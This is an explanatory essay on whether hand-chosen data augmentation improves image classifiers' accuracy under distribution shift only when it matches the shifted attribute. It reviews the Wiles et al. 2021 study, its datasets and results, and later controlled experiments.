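# Does heuristic data augmentation improve generalisation only when it matches the distribution shift?

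## The claim and the ways it can be read

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, usually keeping each example's label (the right answer) unchanged. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped left to right, so the flipped copy gives the model another example with little extra work. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) describe the purpose as teaching a model about invariances, which are changes to the input that should not change its answer. Augmentation is heuristic when people choose the alterations by hand, using what they know about the data. The choice takes some expertise, since an alteration that suits one collection of pictures can fail on another. Flipping helps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, but not on handwritten digits, because a mirrored 2 is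 no longer a 2.

Developers judge a model on examples it did not see in training. If these come from the same source as the training data, the share it gets right is its in-distribution accuracy. Many models are then used on different data, such as tissue samples from a hospital with different staining equipment, or photographs from a wildlife camera in a new forest. This kind of difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on the shifted data, can be far lower. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in the error of image classifiers from 22% on ordinary test photographs to 64% on the same photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions added.

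Augmentation is one of the simplest remedies developers have tried, but they dispute which augmentations work. For example, the developers of a program that sorts pictures of objects by shape might have only red and green objects to train it on, though it will meet blue ones after release. They could augment the training pictures by recolouring or rotating the objects, so that the model sees the same heart in many colours or at many angles. Recolouring targets the difference between training and use, which rotation leaves unchanged. If augmentation helps only when it matches the shift, recolouring can raise accuracy on blue objects but rotation cannot.

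### Attributes and shifts

A more exact vocabulary comes from Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a DeepMind study that compared 19 methods on data with labelled attributes. An attribute is a factor along which examples vary, such as shape, colour, viewpoint or hospital, and one of the attributes is the label to predict. Wiles and colleagues assume that the probability of meeting a given image splits into two parts:

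p(attributes, image) = p(attributes) × p(image | attributes)

The first part is how common each combination of attributes is, such as how often a red heart appears. The second is what an image looks like given its attributes. On this account, a distribution shift changes only the first part, so red hearts may be rarer in one dataset than in another but look the same in both. The shifted attribute is the one whose distribution, or whose correlation with the label, differs between training and test.

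Colour could shift in several ways in the shape example. The training data might contain no blue objects, or only a handful. Or it might contain every colour, but with most hearts red and most squares green, so that a model can do well in training by using colour and ignoring outline. The running example is the first case, where blue is missing. Wiles and colleagues built nearly the same case from dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, by holding out the blue ones.

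An augmentation stands in for the second part of the formula. Someone who knew exactly how attributes give rise to images could draw a blue heart and fill the gap in the training data. Heuristic augmentation "fakes" that knowledge, as Wiles and colleagues put it, with hand-picked functions that are not guaranteed to produce images like those that occur in the world.

### The common augmentations

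A few recipes recur throughout the research.

- Crops with colour jitter are standard for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The training program cuts out a random part of each picture and shifts its colours by a random amount.
- RandAugment, which Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RandAugment*, draws N operations at random from a list of 14 (rotate, shear, change the contrast and so on) and applies them all at one shared strength, M.
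- AutoAugment works from a similar list, but a search algorithm sets the combinations, probabilities and strengths. It trains a small network with each candidate policy and favours the policies that score best on held-out data.
- AugMix runs a picture through several random chains of one to three operations, blends the results, and mixes the blend with the original. In its full form it also penalises the model for giving different answers to different versions of one picture.
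- MixUp, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, averages two training pictures pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangular patch of one picture into another and divides the label according to area.

AutoAugment is a borderline heuristic method, because people wrote the operations but a search chose among them. Wiles and colleagues count it as heuristic. MixUp and CutMix are hard to classify for a different reason. They change the labels as well as the images, and no photograph is 60% dog and 40% cat, so it is hard to name the attribute they vary.

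In every reading of the claim, the baseline is the same model trained to minimise its average error on the training examples, without the augmentation being tested. An augmentation helps under a shift if it raises out-of-distribution accuracy above the baseline by more than accuracy varies between repeated training runs.

### "If" and "only if"

Wiles and colleagues concluded from their experiments that "Heuristic augmentation improves generalization if the augmentation describes an attribute". They wrote "if", not "only if", and "an attribute", not "the shifted attribute". Both differences are easy to lose in retelling, and each changes which experimental results would support the claim.

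The "if" claim is that an augmentation that matches the shift improves generalisation under it. The "only if" claim is that an augmentation that does not match fails to improve it. Neither implies the other. Suppose the shift is to blue objects, so that recolouring matches it and rotation does not. If recolouring always helps but rotation helps too, the "if" claim is true and the "only if" claim is false. If nothing but recolouring ever helps, and recolouring helps only some of the time, the "only if" claim is true and the "if" claim is false.

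"Match" has a loose and a strict sense as well. Loosely, an augmentation matches when it varies any real attribute of the data. Rotation qualifies in the running example, as long as the objects do turn up at different angles. Strictly, the augmentation has to vary the attribute that shifts, which is colour, so recolouring qualifies and rotation does not. Crossing the senses with the claims gives four statements:

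- Loose "if": varying any real attribute of the data improves accuracy under the shift.
- Strict "if": varying the shifted attribute improves it.
- Loose "only if": an augmentation that varies no real attribute does not improve it.
- Strict "only if": an augmentation that leaves the shifted attribute alone does not improve it.

Every strict match is also a loose one, so the loose "if" claim covers more augmentations than the strict "if" claim and is easier to refute. Of the two "only if" claims, the strict one is easier to refute because it rules out a benefit from more augmentations. Taken literally, the 2021 takeaway is the loose "if" claim. The strong reading, that augmentation helps only when it matches the distribution shift, is the strict "only if" claim. These two claims conflict, because rotation should help with blue objects on the loose "if" claim but not on the strict "only if"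 claim. Anyone who cites the takeaway for the strong reading is therefore citing a sentence that conflicts with it.

The text around the takeaway is closer to "only if". Wiles and colleagues report that the best results came from augmentations that approximate how attributes generate images, and add that "otherwise, the model may waste capacity". The idea is that a network has a limited capacity to learn, and learning to ignore a variation that never occurs uses up some of that capacity. But "may" allows for exceptions, and wasted capacity is a reason to expect a smaller gain rather than none.

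Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, come closer to the strict "only if" claim. They study shifts between domains, which are sources of data with their own characteristics, such as individual cameras or hospitals. They argue that generic augmentations like flips "fail to randomize domain-dependent features" and so perform poorly on new domains. *D-GAP* (2025) similarly attributes the disappointing results of generic augmentation to "misalignment with specific distribution shifts". Both claims are weaker than "only if". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that generic augmentations have sometimes improved accuracy on new domains, though the gains are often small and inconsistent, and *D-GAP* describes the poor results as occurring "often".

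On a rival account of why augmentation works, matching the shift would matter much less. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes augmentation as expanding the input space, which makes the model more likely to recognise a new test example. On this account, the expansion need not be in the direction of the shift. An older assumption, which *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) traces to early work on neural networks, is that good augmentations produce images from a distribution "overlapping but different" from that of the training data. This assumption doesn't refer to the test data, and the same paper notes that combinations of augmentations can be highly effective even when the results are quite unrealistic.

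### What would refute each claim

An experiment that compares one augmentation with the baseline under one shift has four possible outcomes. The examples in the table use the strict sense of "match".

| | Accuracy on shifted data rises | Accuracy on shifted data does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Fits both claims (recolouring helps on blue objects) | Refutes "if" (recolouring does not help) |
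| No match | Refutes "only if" (rotation helps on blue objects) | Fits both claims (rotation does not help) |

In the loose sense, rotation moves up to the top row, and its failure would then count against "if".

Only trials of augmentations that do not match the distribution shift can test the "only if" claim. Successes with matching augmentations all fall in the top left cell of the table and have no bearing on that claim, however many there are.

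*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) reports one candidate for the bottom left cell, in which flips and crops improved the recognition of rotated test images that no flip or crop could have produced. A single sound example would refute "only if" as a universal statement, but not a statistical version, that unmatched augmentations help less often or by less. Testing the statistical version takes many comparisons.

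The top right cell needs similar care. In *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, Piratla and Shankar (2020) took networks trained with AugMix and tested them on the same distortions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy was 71.2% on clean images and 65.4% on images distorted at the training strength and not blended with the original. The networks were evidently still sensitive to distortions they had trained on, which undercuts the claim's underlying assumption that a model becomes insensitive to whatever is varied in training. The result does not refute "if", though, because Piratla and Shankar compared distorted images with clean ones, not augmented networks with a baseline.

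An augmentation may also raise accuracy on everything at once. Jeon and colleagues note that in earlier benchmarks, out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise with in-distribution accuracy, so rotation might make the model better at classifying shapes in general, including those of the blue objects. As the claims are worded, that counts as help. A defender of "only if" could reply that the claim was always about the extra loss caused by the shift, not accuracy itself. That is a reasonable claim to test, but it is a different one and needs to be stated before the experiment.

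### Why "match" needs a definition in advance

"Match" without qualification is used here in the strict sense. An augmentation matches a shift when it varies the shifted attribute realistically and preserves the information needed for the label. The second condition matters because a shifted attribute can carry useful information. Gao and colleagues give the example of wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds differ from place to place but also reveal the habitat, and therefore which species are likely. Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds varies the shifted attribute but removes that information. In the shape example, recolouring would break the same condition if the task were to name the colour, because the labels would no longer fit the images.

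"Realistically" is the looser of these conditions, and it can make the argument circular. Suppose rotation turns out to help with blue objects. Someone committed to "only if" can say that rotation matched after all, because it makes the model rely on outlines instead of raw pixel values, which is what a change of colour requires. If recolouring fails, someone defending "if" can say that the new colours were not realistic enough to match. When "match" is defined by the result in this way, both claims are true whatever happens, and neither helps a developer who has to choose an augmentation before seeing the test data.

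Wiles and colleagues illustrate their takeaway with the example of colour jitter, which harms performance on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. But they also note that hospitals' equipment can lead to different staining, so a reader might well have called colour jitter a match before seeing the result. Perhaps ordinary jitter does harm because it produces colours that no stain has. Gao and colleagues also treat stain colour as a misleading feature in these images, and they use a form of jitter that works within the colour space of the stains. The explanation about unrealistic colours may be right, but the failure that prompted it cannot also be evidence for it.

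Psychologists call the general fault HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known, and *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a recurrent trend in deep learning research. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends that researchers declare their hypotheses and falsifiable predictions before they experiment. Preregistration is a stricter form of this, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Others can then compare the finished paper with the plan, though *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that the plan must be detailed enough to allow this.

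For augmentation, the simplest safeguard is to build the shift, because an experimenter who removes the blue objects knows before training that colour is the shifted attribute. With ready-made test sets, researchers have sorted augmentations by name. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test AugMix on unfamiliar distortions, so they removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (patch-erasing) operations, which overlapped with the test distortions, and used no noise or blur in training.

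An augmentation's name is a poor guide to whether it matches a distribution shift. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several models on CIFAR-10, each with overlaid random variants of one type of transformation, and tested them on images with motion blur. None had trained on motion blur, yet the models trained with geometric changes clearly beat the baseline, while those trained with colour changes gained nothing. Geometric changes helped because several slightly shifted copies of an image, laid over each other, look much like a blur. The result is therefore a counterexample to the claim if matching is judged by name, but not if it is judged by appearance.

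An explanation like that, found after the fact, could be a real finding or an ad hoc defence of the claim, and the single experiment can't show which. Mintun and colleagues then measured the similarity between augmentations and distortions separately from the test results. They compared the two using the internal features of a network trained only with default augmentation, so that the measure would not depend on the transformations being studied.

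## The original study: 19 methods on data with labelled attributes

Wiles and colleagues made most of their distribution shifts themselves, so they knew the shifted attribute before they trained any models. But they don't report listing in advance which augmentations matched which shifts, so their results are hard to use as a test of either claim.

### The framework

In the framework, a picture starts from hidden factors, written z, which stand for everything that settles how the picture turns out. The attributes together are y, and the image is x. Each example arises in three steps:

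1. The hidden factors take some value, with probability p(z).
2. The attributes take values that depend on the hidden factors, with probability p(y | z).
3. The image takes a form that also depends on the hidden factors, with probability p(x | z).

Multiplying the three probabilities and adding up over every possible z gives the joint probability of the attributes and the image. Since p(z) p(y | z) equals p(y) p(z | y), the term p(y) can move outside the sum:

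p(y, x) = p(y) × ∫ p(x | z) p(z | y) dz = p(y) × p(x | y)

This is the same two-part split as before, and the integral shows what the second part contains. A red heart can appear anywhere on the canvas, at any size or angle, and p(x | y) covers all the ways it can look.

Since Wiles and colleagues assume that only p(y) shifts, any process that can draw images from p(x | y) can supply the examples that the data collector missed. They write the training distribution that results as a mixture:

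p_aug = (1 − α) × p_reweight + α × p̂(x | y) p(y)

Here p_reweight is the existing training data, resampled so that rare combinations of attributes come up more often. Each example gets the weight p(y) / p_train(y). The term p̂(x | y) approximates the true image-generating process, and α is the share of synthetic images.

Suppose blue hearts should be one in nine images but are only one in 900 of the training images. Resampling gives each of them a weight of 100. If there are no blue hearts, the weight would divide by zero, and there is nothing to resample. Only the second term can then make up for the missing blue hearts.

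Wiles and colleagues set α to 1 for heuristic augmentation, so every training image passes through hand-picked functions that receive no information about its attributes. RandAugment applies the same operations whether the training set lacks blue objects or large ones, so any match with the shift comes from the choice of operations.

The assumption about p(x | y) is easy to accept for drawn shapes, since a program draws a blue heart the same way every time. It is less useful when the attribute is a hospital. Images from a fourth hospital may well look the same in any dataset that includes them, but a training set from three other hospitals doesn't show what they look like. Augmentation can't vary the hospital directly, only properties such as stain colour or sharpness, and someone has to guess which of these differ in the new hospital.

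### Three kinds of shift

In the test data, every combination of attributes is equally common. With three shapes and three colours, each of the nine pairings makes up a ninth of the images. The training data can differ from this in three ways.

**Spurious correlation.** Two attributes go together in training but are independent in the test data. If yᵃ and yᵇ are the two attributes, then for the values that go together:

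p_train(yᵃ | all other attributes) > p_train(yᵃ | all other attributes except yᵇ)

Knowing yᵇ makes a particular value of yᵃ more likely. If nearly all hearts in training are red, learning that an object is a heart raises the probability of red from about a third to nearly one. Wiles and colleagues added N images from the uncorrelated distribution to all images that fit the correlation. They kept N at 1 or more because perfectly correlated data wouldn't show whether the labels referred to shape or colour.

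**Low-data drift.** Some value v of an attribute is much rarer in training than in the test data:

p_train(yᵃ = v) ≪ p_test(yᵃ = v)

Here N is the number of images with the rare values, such as blue objects.

**Unseen data shift.** Some value is absent from training but present in the test data:

p_train(yᵃ = v) = 0 and p_test(yᵃ = v) > 0

This is low-data drift with N set to zero. Wiles and colleagues also require that at least two other values of the attribute occur in training. Training on both red and green hearts gives a model some evidence that colour doesn't affect the label, which training on red hearts alone would not.

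They treat these shifts as building blocks. If the data has a label and one other attribute, the probability of a label is the sum of p(label | attribute) × p(attribute) over the attribute's values. Spurious correlation changes the first term, and the other two shifts change the second.

An augmentation also has to do different things under different shifts. Under spurious correlation, random recolouring can help just by breaking the link between colour and shape, even if the new colours are odd. Under unseen data shift, recolouring has to produce something close to the missing colour or train the network to ignore colour.

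### Datasets and training

The study used six datasets. The numbers in brackets are how many values each attribute can take.

| Dataset | Images | Label | Shifted attribute | Missing under unseen data shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn shapes | Shape (3) | Colour (3) | Blue |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic arm | Shape (6) | Object colour (6) | Four colours |
| Shapes3D | Computer-drawn objects in a simple room | Shape (4) | Object colour (10) | Eight colours |
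| smallNORB | Photographs of toys | Category (5) | Viewing direction (18) | Fourteen directions |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples | Tumour or no tumour (2) | Hospital (5) | Two hospitals |
| iWildCam | Wildlife camera photographs | Animal (186) | Camera location (324) | Dozens of locations |

The viewing direction in smallNORB is the azimuth, the camera's angle around the toy. For spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues used the toys' lighting instead.

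Four of the 19 methods were heuristic augmentations:

- ImageNet augmentation, which is random crops with colour jitter.
- RandAugment, with three operations at strength 5, drawn from a list of sixteen.
- AugMix, with three chains of operations but without the penalty for inconsistent answers.
- AutoAugment, with ready-made policies that earlier researchers had found for ordinary photographs. The policy for CIFAR-10 served every dataset except iWildCam, so one set of choices made for small pictures of animals and vehicles also had to suit drawn hearts and stained tissue.

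The other 15 methods were five network architectures, one learned augmentation, five algorithms for generalising to new domains, two algorithms that adapt to different groups of examples, and two ways of first learning general-purpose image features. The five domain algorithms included a version of MixUp that blends images from different domains, so the results for heuristic augmentation do not include it.

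For the augmentation comparisons, Wiles and colleagues used ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network, with 18 layers for the four simpler datasets and 50 layers for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. They ran each setting with five random seeds and trained more than 85,000 models in all. The baseline networks already used resampling to favour rare combinations of attributes, which makes them a somewhat stronger comparison than networks trained on the raw data.

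The two versions of the paper differ on how the researchers picked the final model from each set of runs. In the 2021 version, Wiles and colleagues write that they used accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. In the 2022 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they write that the held-out images matched the test set's distribution. In both versions, they used separate out-of-distribution images to choose models for unseen hospitals and camera locations.

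Developers rarely have labelled examples from a distribution that is new to the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that using test data to choose models can leak information into the evaluation, and that pretraining on ImageNet carries a similar risk. Their criticism applies to the field's usual methods in general.

Any leak probably had little effect on how heuristic augmentation compared with the baseline. Wiles and colleagues tried the same three learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network) for each augmentation and for the baseline, so test-like images could help to choose among only three candidates in either case. Methods with more settings to tune, such as learned augmentation, had more to gain. Wiles and colleagues compared both kinds of held-out data on Camelyon17 and iWildCam,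 and the relative performance of the methods was similar.

### Results under each shift

ImageNet augmentation was the most dependable of the four heuristic recipes. The table gives the overall pattern, with learned augmentation and pretraining for comparison.

| Shift | ImageNet augmentation | RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment | Learned augmentation | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Consistent gain | Variable | Consistently best | Consistent gain |
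| Low-data drift | Some gain | Variable | Some gain | Consistently best |
| Unseen data shift | Among the best ranked | Ranked well overall, but variable by dataset | Ranked well | Among the best ranked |

The first two rows are based on percentage changes from the baseline, averaged over datasets. For unseen data shift, Wiles and colleagues instead ranked the 19 methods from best to worst on each dataset. A good rank means a method beat most of the others, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether the method beat the baseline on every dataset.

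Learned augmentation comes closest of the study's methods to deliberately matching the shift. Wiles and colleagues trained a network to change the shifted attribute of an image and preserve the rest, for example by turning a red heart green. They then used it to give each training image a randomly chosen value of that attribute. If matching matters, this method should do well, and it performed best of all the methods under spurious correlation.

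Its gains were smaller under the other two shifts, probably because under spurious correlation the training data still contains every colour and shape, and only some pairings are rare. The network can learn what green looks like from the squares and apply it to the hearts. When blue is missing, the network can only swap the colours that are in the training data.

Pretraining means training a network on a large general collection, here ImageNet, before training it on the task itself. It gave larger gains than learned augmentation under low-data drift and unseen data shift, although nobody designed it around the shifted attribute. Pretraining is not an augmentation, so its success can't refute the "only if" claim, but it does show that a network can improve under a shift without training aimed at that shift. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network may already have learned to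 ignore changes in scale, position and colour. If so, pretraining could have some of the same effect as a matching augmentation.

Results also differed greatly between datasets, which the averages do not show. Under unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the four simpler datasets. On Camelyon17, the best results came from augmentation or from DANN, an algorithm that trains a network to use features that do not reveal an image's domain. On iWildCam, two of the alternative architectures did best, rather than any augmentation.

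Heuristic augmentation also performed poorly when Wiles and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, while pretraining and learned augmentation still performed well. This is some evidence against the idea that heuristic augmentation makes up for scarce examples. Adding errors to the labels left the methods' relative performance much the same.

### The test of single operations

Each of the four recipes combines several augmentations, so a good result doesn't show which one helped. For example, on the three datasets where object colour shifts, ImageNet augmentation combines colour jitter, which seems to match the shift, with cropping, which doesn't, and a gain could come from either.

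To separate the effects of RandAugment's operations, Wiles and colleagues tested them one at a time on every dataset under unseen data shift. During training, they randomly either applied the chosen operation to an image or left the image unchanged.

No operation greatly improved performance on every dataset. Inverting the colours improved performance on dSprites and Shapes3D but harmed it on MPI3D, smallNORB and iWildCam. The "color" operation improved performance on most datasets but harmed it on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues call these results "surprising", and they are the main evidence for the claim that augmentation helps if it describes an attribute.

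The results for inversion are the most informative, because dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D all involve naming an object's shape when its colour shifts. Inversion alters colour and leaves shape intact. Judged only by the attribute it changes, it should match the shift equally well in all three datasets, but it did well on two and badly on the third.

A defender of the "if" claim can point to the requirement that the changes be realistic. MPI3D consists of photographs, and a negative of a robotic arm doesn't look like anything the camera would record. In Shapes3D, the floor, walls and object already come in many hues, so an inverted picture may look less out of place. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and it fits dSprites less well. Inverting pure red gives cyan and inverting pure green gives magenta, and neither is the missing blue. Both contain blue light, which pure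 red and green lack, so perhaps inversion gave the network some practice with the blue part of the signal, but an equally good explanation would have been available if inversion had failed.

The results may also be weaker than words like "harms" suggest. For each dataset, Wiles and colleagues plotted how far each operation's performance deviated from the mean, presumably the mean over all the operations. An operation below that mean can still be better than no augmentation. If the baseline scores 70%, the operations average 80%, and inversion scores 76%, inversion would appear as a loss of four points even though it improved on the baseline by six. Conversely, an above-average operation may be worse than the baseline if most of the operations are harmful.

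A deviation from the mean therefore can't settle either claim, even though the experiment includes exactly the trials needed to test the strict "only if" claim. RandAugment's list includes rotation and other geometric changes, which don't change the shifted attribute on dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. But whether rotation did better or worse than the average operation doesn't show whether it beat the baseline.

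Sixteen operations on six datasets also make 96 pairs, and some results will fall far from the mean by chance. A pattern across many pairs would be more convincing than a few striking results, but Wiles and colleagues discuss only two operations in detail.

### Colour, strength and capacity

Object colour is the shifted attribute in three of the six datasets, so a finding that colour changes help "on most datasets" depends a good deal on the choice of datasets. Colour jitter matches the shift on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where Wiles and colleagues call it "essential", so its success there doesn't test whether augmentation also helps when it doesn't match the shift.

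Wiles and colleagues report that colour jitter harms performance on Camelyon17, but the harm is not clear-cut. They also report that augmentation is among the best methods there under unseen data shift, and both ImageNet augmentation and RandAugment include colour changes. Both reports can be true if the other operations help more than the colour changes hurt, or if "harms" means only that colour jitter did worse than the average operation.

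Another problem is that Wiles and colleagues did not tune the strength of the heuristic augmentations. They fixed RandAugment at three operations and strength 5 on every dataset, and tuned only the learning rate for each heuristic recipe. For learned augmentation, they also varied the weight of one term in its training objective. They acknowledge that larger searches might find better results for any of the methods, but would soon become impractical.

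When an augmentation's strength is fixed, a failure is hard to interpret. A small change in colour may be too weak to teach a network to ignore colour, while a strong one may remove details the network needs. A random crop can cut off part of a small heart. An operation that matches the shift can therefore fail because its strength is wrong, and a failure at one strength is little evidence about others. Successes are safer evidence, since one working setting shows that the operation can help.

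If irrelevant augmentations fail because they waste a network's capacity, larger networks should suffer less from them. Testing this would mean training small and large networks with the same augmentation. Wiles and colleagues compared architectures with about 3 million to 86 million adjustable parameters and found no strict relation between size and performance. But they combined the heuristic augmentations with only one size of ResNet per dataset, so their results are compatible with the capacity explanation but don't test it.

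In another experiment, they swapped the label and the shifted attribute in dSprites, so that the task was to name the colour of shapes absent from training. Every method performed almost perfectly. The baseline left almost no room for improvement, so no augmentation could show a benefit, whether or not it matched the shift.

The same experiment complicates the rule that an augmentation must preserve the information needed for the label. ImageNet augmentation alters colours, yet the networks still predicted correctly when colour was the label. The changes were probably too mild to turn one of the three well-separated colours into another. Even full inversion would keep the classes apart, because red, green and blue become cyan, magenta and yellow, and a network can learn that cyan also counts as "red". An augmentation can therefore vary the labelled attribute without destroying the label,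 provided the classes remain distinguishable.

### What counts as describing an attribute

Besides the takeaway, Wiles and colleagues state the condition for success in two other ways. In their practical advice, they say the augmentation should "approximate part of the true underlying generative model", meaning the process that turns attributes into images. In their review of earlier research, they say it should vary a property that is useful for the model to learn to ignore.

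An augmentation can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Rotation describes an attribute of dSprites, the angle of the shapes, and approximates part of how the images are generated. But the training set already contains shapes at many angles, so rotation may add little that is useful. Inversion is a poor model of how the images are generated, but it still did well on dSprites.

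The condition about usefulness nearly defines a match by its result. The condition about approximating the image-generating process is better, because a developer can compare augmented images with real ones before training, but it needs a measure of how good the approximation is, which Wiles and colleagues do not provide.

The study's first practical tip is to use heuristic augmentations that approximate part of the image-generating process, though it describes choosing them without trying every combination as "an open research question". If heuristic augmentation fails, the second tip is to learn an augmentation from the data. The study also recommends pretraining in general, and suggests that more complex approaches, such as the domain algorithms, will bring limited improvements. It concludes that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

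This advice is sensible for a developer who is able to experiment, and the study supports it reasonably well. It supports the loose "if" claim less well, because the researchers fitted the condition to results they had already seen. They could have tested the claim more strongly by marking each of the 96 operation-dataset pairs as a match or a mismatch beforehand, and then comparing each operation with the baseline.

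### Toys seen from new angles

The study's most promising test of "only if" is smallNORB. Under unseen data shift, the networks trained on toys photographed from four directions and had to recognise them from fourteen others. Crops and colour jitter barely imitate this change. Moving the camera around a toy reveals one side and hides another, while a crop only shifts or enlarges what was already visible. The photographs are also greyscale, so colour jitter can do little more than change brightness and contrast.

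If the strict "only if" claim is right, ImageNet augmentation should therefore not beat the baseline on the unseen directions. Under spurious correlation, the shifted attribute is the lighting of the toys, and changes in brightness imitate changes in lighting fairly well. The same augmentation on the same photographs is thus a rough match for the lighting shift and a poor match for the direction shift, so under the claim it should help only with lighting. The comparison isn't perfect, because the kind of shift changes along with the attribute, but it comes closer to isolating the effect of matching than a comparison between toys and tissue samples.

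Wiles and colleagues charted the accuracy of each method on each dataset but did not discuss this contrast. They mention smallNORB mainly as a dataset where pretraining helps greatly and inversion does badly. The good overall rank of ImageNet augmentation doesn't show how it did on smallNORB, because the median comes from six datasets with five seeds each and could stay high even if the augmentation had done badly on every smallNORB run.

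Even if ImageNet augmentation did improve accuracy on the unseen directions, the gain might be general and have little to do with the shift. Checking this would require the same comparison without a shift. Jeon and colleagues included that condition in a larger study built on this framework. They also varied the viewing direction, lighting and camera height in smallNORB, and found across their datasets that heuristic augmentation raised accuracy even when training and test data had the same distribution.

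## Later experiments that control the shift

Jeon and colleagues combined the three basic shifts from the 2021 study. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight datasets, and trained more than 100,000 models. Their main results give each method's change in accuracy from a plain ResNet-18, so a positive number means that an augmentation beat no augmentation. The 2021 test of single operations could not show this. On the datasets with labelled attributes, they also tuned every method on held-out images from the training distribution, without using the test data.

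### Building a combined shift

Real data can contain more than one misleading cue. In ImageNet's volleyball pictures, for example, a network can guess the class from the background or from another object that often appears in the same picture (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023).

In the version of dSprites that Jeon and colleagues use, the label is the shape (square, ellipse or heart). Three other attributes can shift: the object's colour (red, yellow or blue), the background colour (orange, green or purple) and the size. To combine a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift, they pick one attribute for each. For example, in 99% of the training images, squares are red, ellipses are yellow and hearts are blue. No training image has a purple background, and size varies freely. The test set has 810 images, ten for each of the 81 combinations of attributes. The network therefore has to recognise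 a red heart on a purple background, although nearly all the red shapes it trained on were squares and none of the backgrounds were purple.

Colour jitter changes the object and the background together, so it roughly matches both halves of this shift, while rotation matches neither. If the unseen attribute were size instead of background, colour jitter would match only one half of it.

Applying each of the three basic shifts to each of the three attributes gives nine single shifts per dataset. There are 18 ways to apply two different shifts to two attributes, and six ways to apply all three. That makes 33 combinations per dataset and 165 across the five datasets with labelled attributes. The last three pairs come from iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW, a set of satellite images from different regions and years.

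Combined shifts were harder on average, but spurious correlation was so hard alone that adding another shift lowered accuracy very little. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of everyday photographs sorted by what has changed in them, unfamiliar poses lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and unfamiliar backgrounds by 6.6, but the two together lowered it by 24.5, more than the sum of the two. An augmentation that matches only part of the shift can therefore help more when several things change at once. One that removed only the effect of the backgrounds would recover 6.6 points when backgrounds alone changed and 13.1 when poses changed too.

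### Gains across the shifts

The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Controlled" means the five datasets with labelled attributes, averaged over all their shifts.

| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (baseline) | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet augmentation | 69.3 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
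| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |

On the controlled datasets, networks trained from scratch with the four heuristic recipes averaged 69.8%, 7.4 points above the baseline. The next best group of trained methods, algorithms designed to remove spurious correlations, averaged 64.7%. Jeon and colleagues conclude that heuristic augmentation did best overall. They also found that a method that helped under one shift tended to help under others, even if it was designed for a particular one.

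Both findings are hard to reconcile with the strict "only if" claim. The experiments used one fixed setting of RandAugment for coloured shapes, toys seen from new angles and faces with new expressions. If only matching augmentations helped, a fixed recipe would help with a few attributes and do nothing for the rest, so it would be unlikely to come first on average. Its results would also vary from shift to shift, since a method that matches one shift will often fail to match the next. All four recipes helped even when there was no shift to match, which is harder still to reconcile with the claim.

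The consistency is weaker evidence against the "only if" claim than it first appears. It holds across kinds of shift, such as spurious correlation and unseen data, but the claim is about which attributes shift. Colour jitter could help under every kind of shift because colour is one of the shifted attributes in each.

Not all studies find such consistency. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour or angle shifted. IRM, an algorithm that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, raised accuracy from 30.9% to 50.0% when colour shifted but did not help when angle shifted (61.9% before, 61.2% after). An algorithm that chose its training constraint according to how each attribute related to the label reached 70.4% for colour and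 62.4% for angle. Kaur and colleagues also prove that no single constraint of the type they studied can be right for every shift. Their work is about training objectives, not augmentation, but it is a clear case where matching the method to the shift matters.

The small training sets, which had 49 to 1,600 images, probably explain much of the gain without any shift. Even the unshifted training set for Shapes3D had only 65 images for 256 combinations of attributes, so at least 191 combinations were missing. With so few examples, almost any sensible variation might help. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that heuristic augmentation did poorly when training data was scarce. The overall trend stayed similar when Jeon and colleagues tried training sets up to three times larger for Shapes3D and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

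Jeon and colleagues do not subtract augmentation's gain without a shift from its gain with one. The difference would show whether augmentation reduced the extra loss caused by the shift.

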